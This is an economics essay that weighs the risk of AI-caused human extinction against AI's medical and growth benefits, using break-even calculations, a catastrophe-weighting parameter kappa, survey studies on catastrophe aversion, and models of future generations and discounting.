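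If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To save as many in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 41,500. If the only test is whether the benefits to Americans exceed the cost, a cut of 1 in 3.4 million is enough. The 1 in 41,500 figure doesn't depend on the value placed on a life, as long as every life is valued equally.

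Valuing lives differently by country brings the return on AI safety spending closer to the return on malaria nets. The wage studies imply a value of roughly $107,000 per life in low-income countries. At that value, saving a life with nets for $5,000 returns about 21 times its cost, which is similar to Shulman and Thornley's central estimate for safety spending when only American lives are counted. At the US value of $10 million, the nets return 2,000 times their cost. The US value strengthens the argument for AI safety spending over ordinary consumption, but it strengthens the argument for malaria nets more.

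However, a budget of $100 billion would soon run out of lives to save with nets at $5,000 each, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. The objection is therefore strongest for the first few billion dollars, and a larger safety budget would have to be compared with less effective forms of aid. For instance, Center for Global Development (2025) estimates that US humanitarian and food aid costs $17,837 per life saved, compared with $3,457 for health aid.

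The United States has also been cutting this kind of aid. Its spending on global health and humanitarian relief fell by about $5 billion between 2024 and 2025. The Center for Global Development estimates that this could cause a million more deaths in a year. That is an upper estimate because it applies the average cost of saving a life to the cuts, and officials protected some of the most effective programs. The cuts suggest that money the US government saved by spending less on AI safety would probably not go to malaria nets.

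## Should one value price both kinds of death at all?

The value of a life drops out of the medical part of the calculation only because averted deaths and catastrophe deaths carry the same price. Someone who thinks that a death in an AI disaster is worse than a death from cancer can reject that assumption. Let κ (kappa) be the number of ordinary deaths that would be as bad as one catastrophe death. The loss in a catastrophe is then κ times as large as before, and the break-even odds become

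(*ℓ* + *B*/*k*)/κ.

The table uses the earlier example in which AI medicine adds a third to everyone's remaining life and growth brings them 20 years' worth of their present consumption. A *k* of 180 is the US ratio, and a *k* of 780 is the world's ratio when every life is given the US value.

| Benefits counted | κ = 1 | κ = 3 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine only, any value of life | 25% | 10% | 3.2% |
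| Medicine and growth, *k* = 180 | 31% | 13% | 4.3% |
| Medicine and growth, *k* = 780 | 26% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Growth only, *k* = 180 | 10% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Growth only, *k* = 780 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

When both benefits are counted, applying the US value to everyone lowers the break-even risk by less than 5 points, while setting κ to 3 lowers it by 18. When medicine is the only benefit, κ matters just as much, but the value of a life has no effect. When growth is the only benefit, κ and *k* multiply, so tripling either one has the same effect.

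Bostrom's break-even risk of 97 percent (odds of 34 to 1) is harder to lower. A κ of 10 reduces it to 77 percent, and a κ of 34 is needed to reduce it to 50 percent.

Few authors pick a κ explicitly, but Richard Posner did so in effect when he estimated the cost of human extinction in his book *Catastrophe*. According to Rheinberger and Treich's *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), he priced each life at $28 million, deliberately inflating the figure to reflect the horror of the event. Relative to Jones's $10 million, that is a κ of 2.8.

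### Extinction and the sum of its deaths

Jones defends a κ of 1 by taking the point of view of a single person, who has a 10 percent chance of dying whether AI kills a tenth of the population or has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. He adds that people who see a difference between the two might want lower limits on risk. Lashkari raised the same doubt about Jones's later paper, asking whether human extinction is equal to the death of all individuals.

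Bostrom's model also equates the two kinds of death, since its probability of doom can also stand for the fraction of people who die. A critic pointed out that the model would therefore accept an AI that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity, about 8 billion people, if the other 3 percent could then expect to live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. The critic then argued that a 97 percent chance of extinction must be even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild.

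Bostrom replied that the model shows which launches would raise life expectancy, not which ones are acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers are the same. The deal would also leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives, and some people object to such inequality even when everyone had the same chance.

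If the horror comes from the killing or the inequality, it is not evidence for a high κ. Disliking inequality is even a reason for a lower κ. Rheinberger and Treich compare a coin flip in which two people either both live or both die with one in which exactly one of them dies. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but a planner who dislikes unequal outcomes prefers the first, although it is more catastrophic. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, whose example is a family of four that must fly when one of four aircraft is defective. Each person's risk is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, it is very unlikely that some will be left to mourn the others.

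The US president and vice president travel separately for the opposite reason. The country needs one of them to survive. The best case for a κ above 1 is similar, because some of what people value, such as a language, a science or the existence of later generations, can continue if some people survive but not if everyone dies.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how many people share this view. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the step from no deaths to 80 percent or the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse. Only 23 percent in a British sample and 19 percent in an American one chose the second step. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, had expected most people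 to choose the first step, but he thought the second was worse.

The answers put rough limits on κ. If deaths in the smaller disaster count normally, its loss is 80 units and the loss from extinction is 100κ. Going from the smaller disaster to extinction then adds more loss than the smaller disaster itself only if κ is above 1.6. Most participants' answers are therefore compatible with a κ of 1, but also with 1.5.

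Those answers changed easily. When the question mentioned that humanity could have a long future after any disaster short of extinction, the share who found the last step worse rose to 50 percent in Britain and 39 percent in the US. When it described that future as very long and better than today in every way, the shares rose to 77 and 67 percent. So for many people, whether κ is well above 1 depends on whether they are thinking about the future and how good they expect it to be.

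### Do people want mass deaths to count for more?

Researchers have also studied smaller disasters. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two risks with the same expected number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person would prefer 100 accidents that kill one person each to one accident that kills 100. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral between the two because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the VSL, however the deaths are clustered.

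Their review lists 19 results from surveys that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen found that people preferred the more catastrophic option, three found the reverse, and three were mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were.

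The main early result on the other side comes from *Equity and Public Risk* (1982), which asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group and a small independent risk to every member. In a group of 100, with a risk of 1 in 100 each, the expected number of deaths is one either way, but the independent risks leave a 26 percent chance of two or more. Of 118 people, 100 preferred the certain death of one person. In a later attempt to repeat the result, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk instead.

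A concern for fairness may explain many of these answers better than any view about large numbers. In another experiment, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one gave everyone the same small dose, although treating only half the islanders would have saved as many lives in expectation and made a very high death toll less likely. Extinction would kill everyone rather than unfairly single some people out, so a dislike of dooming particular people doesn't justify a higher κ.

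The type of disaster matters too. A study of nuclear accidents found catastrophe aversion but a study of road accidents did not, perhaps because people dread nuclear accidents and feel some control over road accidents. An AI disaster would be more like a nuclear accident. Some European safety regulators also build catastrophe aversion into their rules by requiring an accident ten times as deadly to be more than ten times as rare, but Rheinberger and Treich find little theoretical basis for these rules.

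None of this evidence extends easily to 8.3 billion deaths. Suppose that a disaster that kills *d* people is as bad as *d*^*a* separate deaths. If it kills all *N* people alive, then κ equals *N*^(*a* − 1). The road study's estimate of 0.84 for *a* would make κ about 1/40, while values of 1.05 and 1.1 would make it about 3 and 10. Most of the surveys involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, all of them hypothetical, so they cannot settle the value of κ when raising *a* by just 0.05 roughly triples it.

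*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues from principle that *N* deaths must harm society at least *N* times as much as one, because society should be risk-averse about lives, as people who buy insurance are about money. But people insure their money because each further dollar they lose hurts more than the last. The thousandth victim of a disaster loses no more than the first. The argument works only if the deaths also cause some further loss to society as a whole, such as the loss of its future.

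Surveys about extinction don't yield a κ either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked participants how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, but participants' median estimates of its likelihood were only 5 and 15 percent. Another American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight issues, with healthcare first.

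That suggests a low κ, although the participants may not have been weighing deaths at all. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some first answered the same question about a threat to a city of one million people. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for the rest, but they gave extinction risk no more priority over healthcare and other issues than the rest did. Training participants to multiply probabilities by consequences also didn't change the priority they gave it.

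Government spending is no better a guide. US spending on asteroid defence implies a κ of about a tenth if it reflects considered values, but it may instead reflect neglect.

### A price measured on small risks

Economists estimate the VSL from small risks, and people could not afford to pay in proportion for large ones. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) estimates that a society should be willing to give up 28 percent of a year's consumption to avoid the pandemic's deaths if the disease would kill 0.44 percent of people, and 41 percent if it would kill 0.81 percent. The risk nearly doubles between the two cases, but the amount given up rises by less than half.

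This might support a lower price per death for a large risk of catastrophe if people were paying to remove the risk. With AI, they would instead be accepting a risk in return for benefits, and the two amounts differ greatly when the risk is large. The table uses Jones's utility function with a curvature of 2 and a life-year worth six years of consumption, and assumes that the person's consumption is otherwise constant. The last column shows the result of scaling up the small-risk value in proportion to the risk.

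| One-off risk of death | Permanent cut in consumption to remove it | Permanent rise in consumption to accept it | In proportion to small risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% | 60% |
| 15% | 47% | no rise is enough | 90% |

At a 10 percent risk, people would pay about two thirds of the proportional figure but would demand more than three times that figure. An analyst could therefore use the same preferences to argue for a κ below 1 or above 3.

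Neither would be a real difference between the two kinds of death. Both come from converting lives into money and back, when a dollar is worth more to people who have given up most of their money and less to people who have become rich. Jones's AI models avoid the problem by comparing utilities directly, and no conversion is needed when medicine is the only benefit.

Large risks from AI are also much less certain than the accident rates behind the VSL. Lashkari suggests that people who dislike unknown odds might judge each policy by the worst probability they find credible. If the best guess is a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and the worst credible figure is 15 percent, using the worst figure has the same effect as a κ of 3.4. A consistent pessimist would also assume the smallest credible medical gain, which would lower the acceptable risk further, and the worst case for a world without AI,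 which would raise it. It is unclear whether people dislike unknown odds when they think about catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich cite experiments in which people facing losses, or unlikely events, tended to prefer the unknown odds.

### Future people on the catastrophe side

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If those people count and the rest of the calculation stays the same, κ can become enormous. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the benefits of halving human-made catastrophic risks over the next century. Its main calculation covers a future on the scale of a million years and weights every year of life equally, no matter when someone lives it.

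A million years at today's population would contain 25,000 times as many years of life as the people now alive have left. If κ were that large, medicine that added a third to the lives of everyone alive today would justify an extinction risk of only about 1 in 75,000.

Not everyone accepts that preventing a life is a loss. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* considers the view that creating happy people has no value, or much less value than making existing people happy. If creating happy people has no value, future people add nothing to κ, although the deaths of everyone alive would still be an immense harm.

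Another reply applies even if future people count in full. Ordinary deaths can also remove future people, since some of those who die would have had children. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023), the comparison depends on the share of future lives a disaster removes divided by the share of present lives it removes. For extinction, both shares are 100 percent, so the ratio is 1.

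Suppose a plague kills 10 percent of people. If the population soon recovers and the plague removes only 0.1 percent of all future lives, the ratio is 0.01, and each death in an extinction removes 100 times as many future lives as each death in the plague. If the population stays 10 percent smaller forever, the ratio is 1 and the two numbers are equal.

Alexandrie and Eden examine three standard models of population, and only the Malthusian one predicts a recovery after a disaster that leaves land and machines intact. In that model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with more land have more children until the population returns to its earlier size. In the second model, families aim for a size set by social norms, so nothing makes them have extra children to replace the dead. In the third, parents respond to wages and wealth, and the lasting loss can even be proportionally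 larger than the initial one. Alexandrie notes that none of the three predicts a recovery if a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion.

This argument for treating other deaths like deaths in a catastrophe is stronger for a child who dies of malaria than for an 80-year-old who dies of cancer. Most of the people AI medicine would save are too old to have more children, so saving them would add years of life but few descendants. A large κ therefore remains plausible for anyone who counts future people and assumes that AI would do nothing for them.

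### Future people on both sides

That last assumption is doubtful, because a cure for cancer would also help people who are not yet born. Let *F* be the value of all future lives as a multiple of the value of the remaining lives of people now alive, and let *f* be the proportion by which AI would add to the years that future people live. With medicine as the only benefit, the break-even odds are

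(*ℓ* + *F* × *f*)/(1 + *F*).

If *f* is zero, future people count only as a loss, and κ is 1 + *F*. If *f* equals *ℓ*, future people do not change the break-even risk. With *ℓ* at one third and *F* at 100, that risk is 0.3 percent if future people gain no years of life, 5 percent if their years of life rise by a twentieth, 25 percent if they rise by a third, and 50 percent if they double. As *F* grows, the gain to people alive today matters less, and the break-even odds approach *f*.

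The result depends on what would happen without the AI. If researchers would find the same cures 50 years later, nearly all future people would get them either way, and *f* is close to zero. If this AI were the only route to longer lives, *f* could be large. Launching now therefore looks much better when the alternative is never launching, as in both Jones and Bostrom's simplest model, than when the alternative is launching later.

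Jones shows how much counting future people can raise the result. For the case of a singularity, he compares his usual discounting with a version that gives later generations much more weight. The table shows his break-even risks under each.

| Curvature | Usual discounting, no medical gain | Usual discounting, halved mortality | Less discounting, no medical gain | Less discounting, halved mortality |
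|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.4% | 3.1% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |

Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if medicine doesn't improve, as most people would expect. But if medicine does improve, caring more raises the acceptable risk from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent at a curvature of 2 or 3.

The cause is the discount rate on future years, which falls with the death rate. In the version with less discounting, that rate is 0.55 percent a year without AI, and halving mortality lowers it to 0.05 percent. This raises the value of the future from 1/0.0055, or about 182 years, to 1/0.0005, or 2,000 years. The gain is ten times the possible loss, so the break-even risk is at least 91 percent at any value of life. Lowering the value of a life-year from 6 to 3 raises the break-even risk only from 91.2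 to 91.4 percent.

Most of that gain comes from additional people, because with Jones's fixed birth rate the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, the population would be about 150 times as large as without AI. Jones acknowledges the concern and responds with an example in which the number of births each year is fixed and doubled lifespans justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

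The example supports his point that large risks can still be worth taking, but its figure of 50 percent is much lower than 91 percent and depends on longer lives doubling the population. Suppose instead that the population stays constant, because space is limited or parents choose to have fewer children. Longer lives then mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived does not change. A planner who adds up those years without discounting would accept no extinction risk for the sake of better medicine. The same concern for future generations can therefore justify a risk of 91 percent, 50 percent or zero, depending on what happens to the birth rate.

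### Deaths that births can replace

Growiec and Prettner express the difference between the two kinds of death through discounting. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of an ordinary death and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. For a purely selfish person with no other reason to discount, each further year in the future is worth

(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)

times as much as the year before. The two risks enter in the same way, because that person is equally dead in both cases. For someone who cares about a whole family line, or a planner who cares about everyone, the factor is

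(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*),

where *b* is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms multiply to 1 and only the extinction risk is left.

Suppose that the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1 percent a year and that AI would halve ordinary mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. A selfish person's expected remaining life would rise from about 91 years to 167, which would justify accepting up to a 45 percent risk of immediate extinction. For the planner with a constant population, the future is worth 1,000 years whether or not mortality falls, so the lower mortality justifies no extinction risk. If births instead stayed at the old rate, as in Jones's model, the lower mortality would again justify a large risk.

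Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's point of view, which lies between those of the selfish person and the planner. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so a birth only partly makes up for a death, and ordinary mortality still carries some weight.

But a planner who treats births as full replacements for deaths would, oddly, see no value in curing a fatal disease if people then had fewer children. The VSL exists because people will pay to stay alive themselves, and people with children still buy safer cars. Anyone who takes the VSL as evidence of what matters therefore has to give ordinary deaths some weight of their own. That rules out an infinite κ but leaves open whether it should be 1, 10 or 1,000, because what people pay for their own safety doesn't measure the value of humanity's survival beyond their own lives.
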